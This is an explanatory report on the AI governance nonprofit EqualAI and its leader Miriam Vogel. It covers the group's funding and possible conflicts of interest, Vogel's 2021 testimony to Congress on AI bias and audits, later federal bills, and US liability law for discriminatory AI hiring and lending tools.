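# EqualAI and Miriam Vogel: congressional testimony and US AI policy advocacy

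## What is EqualAI, and how does Miriam Vogel take part in US AI policy?

EqualAI is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, DC, that helps companies manage the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) they build or use, and advises policymakers on the same subject. Miriam Vogel, a lawyer who worked in the Obama White House and the Justice Department, has led it almost from its start. She has testified to Congress and has chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a committee of outside experts set up at Congress's direction to advise the president and the White House on AI policy. EqualAI is small, with five employees and about $823,000 in spending in 2024. Most of its income comes from its member companies.

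### Founding and purpose

EqualAI started as a project of LivePerson, a company that sells customer-service chat software. Robert LoCascio, LivePerson's founder and chief executive, launched it in June 2018 at the Cannes International Festival of Creativity, with an initial focus on gender bias. The announcement, LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018), lists Arianna Huffington, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University among the backers. LoCascio pointed out that women held fewer than 20% of technical roles at the largest technology companies. The concern was that the people building AI might program the industry's existing inequalities into its next products.

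Vogel became the first executive director that winter, and later president and chief executive. According to LivePerson's *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018), she had led President Obama's Equal Pay Task Force, which promoted equal pay for women, and then the creation of the Justice Department's implicit bias training for federal law enforcement. EqualAI was founded on the idea that implicit bias, or unconscious stereotyping, enters AI systems through the people who design, train and test them, usually without their noticing. In an open letter that EqualAI (2019) published soon after she arrived, Vogel gave the example of software that sorts job applications. A personnel department may save hours by using it and never learn that it is discarding good candidates who are women or members of minorities.

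By 2021 the stated purpose had widened beyond gender. Vogel (2021), in *Testimony of Miriam Vogel*, told a House task force that EqualAI "was founded with the express purpose of reducing unconscious bias in AI systems." The description on EqualAI's home page in May 2026 was broader still and did not mention bias. It offered to help "companies, policymakers, and institutions implement effective AI governance frameworks" and to build trust in AI. EqualAI's appeal to business has also broadened. Its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) offers directors a way to guard against liability and turn governance into a competitive advantage.

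### What it offers companies, policymakers and lawyers

In her 2021 testimony, Vogel named three groups that EqualAI tries to serve, the first being companies. EqualAI teaches them responsible AI governance, meaning a company's internal rules, roles, tests and records for managing the harms and legal risks of the AI it builds, buys or uses. Vogel told the task force that the first step is often to persuade a company that it is an AI company. A bank or retailer may not think of itself that way, even though it uses software to help decide whom to hire or lend to. She compared this with cybersecurity, which most firms did not plan for twenty years ago but now treat as routine.

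In a podcast interview, Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023), Vogel said that under such governance a company should set out in advance what would stop it from using a system, name a senior executive who answers for AI decisions, and record what it tested and on whom. Those records matter because a high average success rate can hide poor results for some groups. Vogel gave the example of a cancer-screening tool whose makers had measured its high success rate mostly on white men. A doctor who did not know this might trust the tool's all-clear for a patient from a group it did not work well for.

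EqualAI publishes a checklist and an impact assessment questionnaire to guide companies through these steps. It also runs a training course for senior executives, the EqualAI Badge Program, which it launched in 2021 with the World Economic Forum. Executives learn how to set up and maintain AI governance, join a network of peers, and receive a certificate. The badge, as EqualAI describes it, certifies that a person has learned best practices and does not show customers that any AI system has been tested.

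Graduates of the course and other executives meet at a yearly summit. EqualAI's *Responsible AI Summit* lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Salesforce among the companies that have taken part. The 2023 meeting produced a governance framework for organisations of any size. The 2024 meeting, which the research organisation RAND cosponsored, dealt with how a company can measure whether its governance works. *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarised the discussion and identified obstacles, including technical ones. The paper records what participants thought, and because Vogel co-wrote it, it is not an outside evaluation of EqualAI.

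Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) observed that more than 40 other organisations, frameworks and policy papers already covered the same ground as the 2023 framework, and that one more might help or might "simply add to the clutter."

EqualAI runs a workshop for congressional staff who work on AI legislation, and Vogel also briefs members directly. In the 2023 interview, she described presenting to an AI task force formed by a group of centrist House Republicans and the New Democrats, a group of moderate Democrats. Lawyers are the third audience, because a company's lawyers have to spot legal risks before they lead to lawsuits. EqualAI gives them courses that count towards the continuing education many states require.

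### Who pays for EqualAI

EqualAI's income in 2024 was $542,701, according to its tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces. Membership dues made up $500,000 of this, or 92%. The rest came from contributions ($27,500), badge fees ($15,000) and a little interest. Spending exceeded income by $280,730, mainly because of salaries, and EqualAI covered the deficit from its reserves.

The return also shows that EqualAI is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues such as trade associations and chambers of commerce, rather than a charity. Its mission, according to the return, is to "promote the common interest of companies that create or use" AI systems, through standard setting, policy solutions and other measures. EqualAI controls a separate charity, the EqualAI Charitable Foundation, whose mission is to educate the public about safe and effective uses of AI, according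 to Charity Navigator's *Equalai Charitable Foundation*. The foundation has been tax-exempt since May 2023 and has revenue of roughly $300,000 a year, according to Holdings' *Equalai Charitable Foundation*.

LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022) lists LivePerson, Verizon and the analytics company SAS as members. EqualAI's *Membership* page, which is undated but later, lists AWS, M&T Bank, PepsiCo, SAS, Starbucks, Verizon and Priceline. AWS and SAS are developers, which build and sell AI systems. The others are mostly deployers, which use AI in their own business. The two groups do not always want the same thing from lawmakers, since a rule that puts a duty on one may relieve the other.

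Individual donors are harder to trace because the public version of the return withholds contributors' names, as the law allows. Impala's nonprofit database profile, *EQUALAI INC*, lists a $50,000 grant from the Uplift Community Foundation in California, but the return shows only $27,500 in contributions.

LivePerson's role has shrunk. EqualAI's *Leadership* page once listed LoCascio and LivePerson's general counsel as board members, alongside people from Salesforce, SAS and the Motion Picture Association. Both LivePerson directors left in October 2024.

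### The conflict-of-interest concern

EqualAI advises people who write rules for AI, and about 90% of its income comes from companies that would have to follow those rules. This can be a problem even if everyone acts in good faith. A company that dislikes what EqualAI tells Congress can stop paying its dues, which EqualAI would find hard to ignore because it already runs a deficit. Members with voting rights also elect the board. If these ties affect EqualAI's advocacy, they probably lead it to avoid asking for some measures, such as heavier penalties or an outright ban on some use of AI, and outsiders would struggle to detect that.

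EqualAI has a second, smaller interest because it sells training in AI governance, and a law that made governance compulsory would bring it customers. This could conflict with the members' interest in light regulation. But badge fees were $15,000 in 2024, so they are unlikely to influence EqualAI as much as the dues do.

The safeguards described in the tax return don't address either problem. Directors and officers must disclose a financial interest in any party to a transaction the board is considering, and must abstain from the vote, but this rule doesn't cover policy positions that suit a director's employer. EqualAI counts six of its seven voting directors as independent, but on this form the word refers only to a director's financial dealings with the nonprofit itself, so someone employed by an AI company can qualify.

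EqualAI argues for working with companies partly because they can act now. In the 2023 interview, Vogel said that AI already affects who gets a job interview, a loan or a correct diagnosis, while specific standards and new laws are still on their way. Only companies can take many of the necessary steps, because they hold the data and decide when a system goes into use. In the 2019 letter, Vogel had also argued that the problem was too big for any one organisation or government. This part of the case is strong, because even a strict law would depend on people inside companies who know how to comply with it.

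Vogel also argues that governance is good for business. In an interview published by LivePerson (2022), she said that a company committed to it "has a competitive advantage" because it will have its customers' trust and a broader base of consumers. More recently, in Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI’s President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, she predicted that companies would come to see governance as competitive infrastructure rather than a compliance task. The business argument is less convincing, at least for the people most exposed to harm. The podcast's host asked how a job applicant would know whether an employer's software had passed through any of these checks, and Vogel replied that seals of approval would come eventually. Until they do, a rejected applicant has no way to favor careful employers over careless ones. EqualAI's members sign a statement committing them to best practices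 in testing their AI, but the membership page doesn't describe any check on whether they comply.

EqualAI's funding does not determine its positions, however, so each is best judged separately. In her 2021 testimony, Vogel supported a legal requirement that AI systems in important uses be open to outside audit, which would impose costs on the kind of company that pays EqualAI's dues.

### How an outside group reaches federal policy

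Lobbying is the best-documented way to influence AI policy. *Generative Influence*, an analysis of disclosure data by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. EqualAI does not appear to be a large part of this. A web search found no federal lobbying registration for it, though the official database may contain one. On its 2024 tax return, EqualAI answered yes to a question about having only in-house lobbying costs, which on the standard form means $2,000 or less.

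That figure is a poor guide to a group's activity, because much of what shapes policy does not count as lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the federal law on registration, exempts four kinds of communication that matter here:

- **Invited testimony.** A congressional committee asks a witness to submit a written statement and answer questions. The statement becomes part of the public record, and staff can draw on it when they draft a bill. The committee has no duty to do anything with it. Vogel's 2021 appearance before the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was of this kind.
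- **Advisory committees.** The government appoints outside experts to study a subject and make recommendations. Members get regular access to officials, and their reports carry some official standing, but the president can ignore them. A chair speaks for a group and has to find wording that the group will accept, so a committee's report is weak evidence of what its chair personally wants. NAIAC had 25 experts when Vogel described it in 2023.
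- **Comments on agency drafts.** An agency publishes a draft and invites anyone to respond in writing. When the draft is a binding regulation, the agency must address the significant comments or risk losing in court. Draft guidance usually carries no such obligation.
- **Published legal analysis.** An article can set out how existing law applies to a new technology before many courts have ruled on it, and judges, lawyers and congressional staff may then adopt its reasoning. EqualAI took this route in a 2024 law journal article with Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security.

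Much of EqualAI's policy work involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and guidance on subjects from units of measurement to encryption. NIST does not police companies. Outside groups can take part in its work at several stages. Vogel moderated a panel at a NIST workshop in October 2021, and NIST (2024) lists EqualAI in its AI safety consortium, along with companies such as Google and advocacy groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

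Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST released the first version in January 2023. Its four functions are *govern* (assign responsibility and set policy), *map* (work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect), *measure* (test for the risks found) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). Each organisation chooses its own tests and limits. Vogel told Axios in 2023 that the framework "helps a lot of the way on operationalization ..." and EqualAI built its impact assessment questionnaire on the framework to try to fill part of that gap.

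"Voluntary" means that a company can disregard the AI RMF without breaking any law. By contrast, a company that violates an act of Congress, or an agency regulation issued under one, can face a lawsuit, a fine or a court order. For example, an employer that uses AI to screen applicants and never tests it for unequal treatment has ignored the AI RMF, but faces no legal penalty for that alone. If the software then screens out qualified applicants because of a disability, the employer may have violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the applicants can take legal action even if no one intended the result.

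Guidance can also become binding later. A legislature can write it into a statute, a government department can require suppliers to follow it, and companies can put it in a contract. Vogel said in the 2023 interview that policymakers were already looking for ways to apply the framework's practices to the government's own use of AI and to include them in international agreements.

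## What did Vogel ask Congress to do?

Vogel made her requests in written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on October 13, 2021. Most concerned public money, clearer rules or the government's own use of AI. The most demanding was for a law requiring AI systems in "pivotal functions", such as hiring and lending, to be open to outside audit. Congress has since passed two laws on how federal agencies buy and use AI, but senators had introduced both bills before she testified. Bills resembling her other main requests had not advanced beyond a committee vote by August 2026.

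### Bias at every touchpoint

The testimony starts from what Vogel called EqualAI's "operating thesis", that bias can enter an AI system at every point where people shape it, from choosing the problem and designing the system to collecting the data, building the model and testing it. At each stage, the team's own experience limits what it thinks to check. Vogel concluded that each stage is also a chance to remove bias, so a company should manage risk throughout and not just inspect the finished product.

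An algorithm discussed at the hearing shows how much an early choice can matter. Optum, a health services company, sold it to help hospitals pick patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, cited it as a case in which outside researchers had been able to work backwards and find the bias, according to the House Financial Services Committee's official transcript, *Beyond I, Robot* (2022).

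The Optum case supports the idea of touchpoints, but it fits less well with EqualAI's emphasis on implicit bias. The designers could cause this harm without holding any stereotype about Black patients, by picking a convenient measure and not asking whom it would misrepresent.

### The five pillars and their requests

EqualAI's framework for companies has five "pillars", and Vogel attached a request to Congress to each.

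Vogel's first request, "invest in the pipeline", was about who learns to build AI. She told the task force that only 22 states had standards for teaching computer science in schools and only 15 required high school courses in it. She asked Congress to pay for teachers to learn and teach coding in public schools. She also wanted more money for research on ethical AI in higher education, including at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), other minority-serving institutions and community colleges.

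She argued, in part, that homogeneous teams are more likely to produce biased algorithms than diverse ones. She attributed this to research, but the links in that passage lead to press articles. The evidence is more mixed than her wording suggests. Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested a related idea in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), an experiment in which about 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and knowledge of AI ethics. The researchers found that biased training data caused most of the biased predictions, and they found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them.

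This gives some support to mixed teams, because their members' mistakes may partly cancel out, but not to the assumption that engineers from underrepresented groups produce less biased work individually. The experiment didn't test whether people in a mixed team would catch each other's oversights in discussion, since participants built their algorithms alone. There are other reasons to widen access to computing education, such as who gets well-paid jobs, and they apply whether or not it reduces bias.

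Vogel's second pillar, "hire and promote with your values", is about how a company treats its own staff. She recommended training managers to recognise implicit bias, keeping people involved in decisions, and repeatedly testing hiring software with invented candidates. She asked Congress to clarify that laws against employment discrimination apply equally to decisions that AI makes or supports. The request involved no new prohibition and was probably the least controversial item on her list. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade association for software companies, told the same hearing that anything illegal for a person to do should stay illegal when an AI system does it.

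For the third pillar, "evaluate your data", Vogel proposed that Congress specify what information should accompany a dataset when one organisation sells or shares it, like a nutrition label on food. A label on a set of past mortgage decisions might list the years and states it covers, the share of applicants from each racial group, and whether it includes people whom lenders turned down. A buyer who learned that only 3% of the records came from rural applicants could collect more of them, or warn users that the model might work badly for that group. Sellers could not always supply these details. US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants for their race outside mortgage lending, so the data behind a credit card model may not record it.

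The fourth pillar is "test your AI". Vogel advised companies to decide which biases they will test for, at which stages and how often. She argued that AI needs routine checks because it "constantly iterates and learns new patterns" from new data. That is true of some systems, but many stay fixed until their developer retrains them. Fixed systems still need repeat tests because the people they assess can change.

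Vogel said Congress could help by making algorithmic audits a normal practice and by collecting information on each company's AI governance plan and the person responsible for it. Companies could submit this information in routine filings to bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Regulators would learn from these filings whether a plan existed and whom to call, but not whether the company followed the plan or what its tests had found.

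In her last pillar, "redefine the team", Vogel asks companies to have products tested before release by people from groups missing from the design team or the data. She wanted the government to set an example by following these practices in the AI it develops and buys, and by publishing what it learns. In her spoken testimony she added that agencies should ask vendors whether they do the same. This could have more effect than it seems, because a company that wants a federal contract has a reason to produce test results that no law requires.

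### Mandatory audits, retraining and a bill of rights

Vogel's proposals outside the five pillars included an audit requirement. She wrote that EqualAI would support "mandates for auditable AI" in pivotal functions, which would let outsiders query the system using synthetic or real cases. She also called for an "expectation" of routine external audits with public results. As worded, the mandate could require a lender to make its model available for testing without requiring anyone to test it. She did not say who would choose the auditors or what result would count as a failure.

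An example with invented numbers shows what such an audit could do. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 1,000 pairs of hypothetical applicants. The two people in each pair have the same income, debts, credit score and loan request, but one lives in a mostly white ZIP code and the other in a mostly Black one. The model gives these answers:

| Model's decision | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Approves both applicants | 610 |
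| Approves only the applicant from the mostly white area | 110 |
| Approves only the applicant from the mostly Black area | 20 |
| Rejects both applicants | 260 |

The approval rates are 72% for the mostly white areas (610 + 110 out of 1,000) and 63% for the mostly Black areas (610 + 20). If the racial makeup of an area made no difference, the 130 split decisions should go roughly 65 each way. A division of 110 to 20 is far too uneven to be chance. The auditor has found, without seeing any of the model's code, that it treats otherwise identical people differently according to where they live. Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University, explained at the hearing that this matters even if the model never receives an applicant's race, because Americans live in such segregated neighborhoods that a ZIP code can stand in for race.

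Now suppose the lender removes ZIP codes and approves everyone with a credit score of at least 680. The same audit would find no difference, because both people in every pair have the same score. But if 60% of the lender's white applicants and 40% of its Black applicants reach 680, the approval gap among real applicants is 20 percentage points, more than twice the gap the first audit found. Whether that gap is lawful depends partly on whether the lender can justify the rule. To detect the gap, an auditor needs the lender's actual decisions and a way to know or estimate each applicant's race.

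Invented applicants also never repay or default, so tests using them cannot show whether the model predicts repayment equally well for each group. Such tests miss people who never applied because the lender's advertising didn't reach them. Vogel's proposal allowed for real cases too, which could partly address these limits if the law also gave auditors access to lenders' records.

Her proposals on retraining were more conventional. Vogel cited estimates that businesses alone could retrain 45% of workers at risk of losing their jobs, and that government help could raise this to 77%. The United States spent about 0.1% of GDP on retraining, a fifth of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She suggested tax breaks for companies that train their staff, loan forgiveness for computer science graduates who teach in schools, staff exchanges between government and business, and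 a study of which jobs AI was likely to create.

Finally, Vogel backed the "AI bill of rights" that two White House science officials had proposed the week before. She expected it to ensure that people would know when AI influenced a decision about their rights and have some recourse if it harmed them. The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, shared her enthusiasm but said he had not yet seen even a draft.

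### How the hearing went

The 76-minute hearing was held by video. The five witnesses were Vogel, Broussard, King, Cooper and Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They rarely clashed directly, according to the House Financial Services Committee's transcript, but they differed on how much the government should require.

Broussard wanted the most regulation. She wanted regulators to sort AI uses into high and low risk, as the European Union had proposed, and to register and audit the high-risk ones. She also favored a "regulatory sandbox", a protected setting in which a company tests its algorithms for bias and fixes them while regulators get a limited view. Cooper preferred that companies assess and document the risks themselves, under a framework flexible enough for uses as different as hiring and crop management. Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio, the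 senior Republican, warned that heavy regulation would slow innovation and protect established firms from startups. King said that a firm that slows down to consider ethics may lose the market to a faster competitor, which is a reason to doubt that companies would do enough on their own.

Foster and Gonzalez both asked whether checking a system's outputs is enough, or whether someone has to look inside it. Vogel answered that both matter. She said that testing outputs is especially useful for the many systems already in use, while sensitive uses also call for some understanding of how the system works. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who had once run a utility, doubted that such understanding was always possible. He had built an algorithm that predicted his company's revenue very well, but he had no idea how it worked. King suggested changing a model's inputs one at a time and seeing how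 the prediction changed. Casten replied that this works with a small number of known inputs, but that he did not know how anyone could audit a neural network with a practically unlimited number, and his time ran out before anyone resolved the question.

Foster also wondered whether Congress was about to hold AI to a stricter standard than people. He noted that most of the witnesses wanted minimum diversity in training data, but that no one requires a bank officer to have friends of different races. He and Gonzalez pointed to reports that online lenders had done better than traditional banks at getting pandemic relief loans to minority customers. When Foster asked what standard AI should meet, Vogel said "we don't know" yet, because AI outperforms people at some narrow tasks and does badly where context matters.

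Vogel's strongest proposal, a legal mandate for audits, got little attention, partly because she did not raise it aloud. In her five-minute statement, she recommended routine audits but did not mention the mandate. When Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked what role independent auditors should play, Vogel said the country should build the infrastructure to support more auditing, and again did not mention a requirement. Alma Adams, a North Carolina Democrat, raised the request about HBCUs, and Vogel replied that they produce a quarter of Black graduates in science and technology fields. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, covered the hearing without mentioning Vogel. Of the five witnesses, only Yong has written answers to members' follow-up questions in the published record.

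### Other appearances before Congress

Web searches found no other hearing at which Vogel testified, although committee archives may hold a written statement. In late 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer also held nine AI Insight Forums, which were private meetings between senators and invited guests rather than hearings. Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) lists neither Vogel nor any other EqualAI representative among the attendees of the second to ninth forums. Two people with links to EqualAI did attend, but on behalf of their own organisations. Reggie Townsend of SAS, an EqualAI member company, attended the forum on high-impact uses of AI, and Michael Chertoff, who later wrote the law journal article with Vogel, attended the one on elections.

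### What Congress did about each request

Vogel's requests most clearly match later law on the government's own use of AI. In October 2022 Congress required AI training for federal employees who buy technology. That December it passed the Advancing American AI Act, which told agencies to list how they use AI and called for safeguards in their contracts. Senators had introduced both bills earlier in 2021, before she testified, so her testimony cannot have prompted them, though it may have added support.

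Most of the activity on Vogel's other requests is more recent. The table shows bills that come close to what she wanted, as they stood in August 2026. They are drawn from the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, and from the House Science Committee's published votes from a June 2026 session.

| Vogel's request | Similar bill | Progress | Source |
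|---|---|---|---|
| Money for teaching coding | LIFT AI Act: grants for AI teaching materials and teacher training in schools | Committee approved it 34–1 | House Science Committee |
| Confirmation that job discrimination law covers AI | No Robot Bosses Act: limits on automated decisions about workers, including any use that prevents compliance with civil rights law | Introduced | Steptoe |
| Dataset labels | READ AI Models Act: voluntary templates from NIST for documenting AI models | Committee approved it 35–0 | House Science Committee |
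| Dataset labels | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act: required public information on training data for foundation models | Introduced | Steptoe |
| Governance plans in filings | FRONTIER Act: published risk plans from large developers of the most advanced models | Introduced | Steptoe |
| Mandatory auditability | Algorithmic Accountability Act: required assessments of automated decision systems | Introduced | Steptoe |
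| Tax breaks for retraining | AI Workforce Training Act: a credit of 30% of training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year | Introduced | Steptoe |
| AI bill of rights | AI Civil Rights Act: protection from algorithmic discrimination and a right to sue | Introduced | Steptoe |

Some of these matches are loose. The FRONTIER Act deals with catastrophic risks, whereas Vogel was concerned with discrimination by ordinary employers and lenders. The LIFT AI Act is more about understanding AI than learning to code.

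Measures on education and voluntary documentation won votes from both parties in committee, while the bills that would force companies to prevent or check for discrimination stalled. The lead sponsors of the No Robot Bosses, Algorithmic Accountability and AI Civil Rights Acts are all Democrats, and Republicans control both chambers. But in the same session the House Science Committee also rejected two education amendments. One would have written into law a National Science Foundation programme that helps HBCUs and other minority-serving institutions expand AI research and teaching, and the other would have allowed up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. Vogel had asked for money for these kinds of institution.

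The debate over federal purchasing has also changed since 2021. One bill on Steptoe's list would require agencies that use or buy consequential algorithms to maintain a civil rights office that reports to Congress on bias. Another, from the Wyoming Republican Harriet Hageman, would stop agencies from buying language models that do not follow "unbiased AI principles", such as historical accuracy and objectivity. Only the first bill uses "bias" as Vogel did, to mean unequal treatment of groups.

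Pressley returned to the issue four years after she questioned Vogel, asking a witness at a December 2025 House Financial Services hearing whether Congress should prohibit AI that discriminates (Rep. Pressley's office, *Pressley Calls for New Civil Rights Protections in the Age of AI*, 2025). In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills on protecting children online (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). Civil rights groups objected that the committee had done nothing about discrimination. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) cites the coalition's own poll, in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to have to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. That would be a heavier burden than Vogel's proposal, which only required companies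 to let others look for discrimination.

By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

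## What are EqualAI's positions on AI legislation and legal liability?

EqualAI's main legal argument is that existing US law covers AI, and that a company can be liable for a system it uses even if another company built it. Vogel set this out most fully in a 2024 law journal article and has repeated it in interviews since. She also thinks new rules are necessary, but the article surveys federal bills without endorsing any of them. EqualAI's position on preemption, where federal law displaces state law, is unclear.

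### The argument of the 2024 article

Vogel, Chertoff and colleagues wrote *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* for lawyers and executives who assume that AI is unregulated. They argue that most laws govern what a company does, not the tool it uses. They cite a 2023 resolution by the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, stating that people and companies cannot shift legal responsibility to an algorithm.

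Two of the four authors, Vogel and Jim Wiley, worked at EqualAI, as the article discloses. But they signed it as individuals, so it is closer to Vogel's own view than to a formal EqualAI position.

Vogel and colleagues conclude that new regulations "will indeed be necessary", but expect courts to settle most questions about liability under existing laws. They cite a Stanford count of more than 100 AI-related cases in the United States in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016.

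### What each body of law requires

Federal discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment by employers, landlords and lenders on grounds such as race, sex and disability. Some claims require proof of intent, but under the theory of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. This theory matters for AI because a model can learn a harmful pattern that nobody intended.

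The best-known hiring case in the article did not need it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. A rule written into software is much easier to prove than a hidden pattern in a model. Lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if they used a model they do not understand.

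Consumer protection law bars unfair and deceptive business practices, including false claims about what an AI product can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and its remedies can go beyond money. In 2021, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them. Financial regulators have similar powers over investment firms. In March 2022, Vogel testified to a Securities and Exchange Commission advisory committee about bias in financial AI.

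The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the type of data and the state. A website aimed at children under 13 needs a parent's consent before it collects their personal information. The company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million over a weight-loss app marketed to children as young as eight, and had to destroy the algorithms derived from their data. Health privacy law is less clear. A patient sued Google and the University of Chicago's hospital, arguing that AI could be used to identify patients from their records even after the hospital removed identifying details. The court dismissed the case because the patient had not established damages, leaving the larger question unanswered.

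In contract law, much depends on whether AI software is a good or a service. A seller of goods implicitly promises that they are fit for ordinary use, and sometimes for the buyer's particular purpose. A developer can often disclaim these promises, leaving the deployer to bear the loss if the system fails. Vogel and colleagues also ask whether a company has consented to a deal when its AI agreed to terms the company did not foresee. They knew of no court that had ruled on this.

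Tort law covers injuries and other harms outside a contract. A person suing for negligence must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. That is difficult when an AI system's errors are unpredictable and hard for its supervisors to spot. Product liability can be easier on the victim because it may not require proof of carelessness, but it applies to products, not services. The claimant must still show that the defect existed when the system left the developer's control, although the system may have changed since with new data. Many claims also require evidence of a reasonable alternative design, and the industry has not agreed on what that would be.

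The article predicted that courts might treat more AI as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida did so, allowing a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

Intellectual property law raises separate questions about a model's training data and its output. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, so it protected the text and arrangement of one comic book but not the individual images, which the artist had made with the image generator Midjourney. Whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission depends on "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer took and the effect on the work's market. Vogel and colleagues described a 2023 ruling that a jury should decide whether a legal search company could copy case summaries from its rival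 Westlaw. In February 2025 the same judge changed course and rejected the main fair use defence himself. Four months later, a judge in California found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Vogel and colleagues expected courts to answer these questions, and courts are doing so, but slowly and not always in the same way.

### A worked example: who is liable for a biased hiring tool?

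Suppose an employer licenses a screening tool from a software company, and 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The tool advances 60 of the men and 40 of the women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67 (40% ÷ 60%). Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a harmful effect on the group with the lower rate. To reach 0.8, the tool would have needed to advance at least 48 women.

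The guideline is a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. If the tool were equally likely to advance men and women, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. If six of ten men and four of ten women had advanced, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

The rejected women could sue the employer under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. The employer could not defend itself by arguing that it did not build the tool or intend the result. But the ratio alone would not win the case. The women would have to identify the practice that caused the gap, or show that they could not separate the parts of the hiring process. The employer could then defend the tool as job-related and necessary for the business, for example with evidence that its scores predict job performance.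 Even then, the women could win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt an equally useful method with a smaller gap.

Suing the software company is harder because Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and their agents, and a software company isn't obviously any of these. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test case. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in February 2023. He said he had applied for as many as 100 jobs through its system since 2018 and that every employer had turned him down. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

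In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the traditional hiring task of deciding whom to reject. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

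Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. The Council on Foreign Relations transcript *The Rules of AI* shows a corporate lawyer mistakenly telling a panel that included Vogel in late 2025 that a court had already found bias. The age claim also has a legal weakness, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Those rulings don't bind a court in California.

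If courts uphold the agency theory, vendors as well as employers can be held liable. In the example, the women could sue both companies. The employer could also try to recover its costs from the vendor, depending on their contract.

### What happens when the government stops enforcing the law?

Much of the article's evidence on discrimination consists of federal agencies' promises to act. In April 2023, the EEOC, the Justice Department, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau jointly pledged to use their powers against bias in automated systems. In May, the EEOC published guidance on how the four-fifths guideline applies to hiring algorithms, including those developed by companies other than the employer.

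The Trump administration has since withdrawn much of that support. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to work towards eliminating the theory as far as the law allows. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September, complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the theory to organisations that receive federal funds.

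But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the women in the example could still sue. They would first have to file a complaint with the EEOC, but after 180 days they could ask for permission to go to court even if the agency had done nothing. A court could award them back pay and legal fees and order a change to the practice, but it could not award the compensatory or punitive damages that the law allows for intentional discrimination.

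In practice, this leaves large gaps. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, or how it treated other applicants. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, but a private plaintiff usually has to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before getting them. Because one applicant's lost wages may not cover the cost of experts, lawyers have the most reason to take cases with many potential plaintiffs, like Mobley's. An applicant to a firm with 50 employees is much less likely to find a lawyer.

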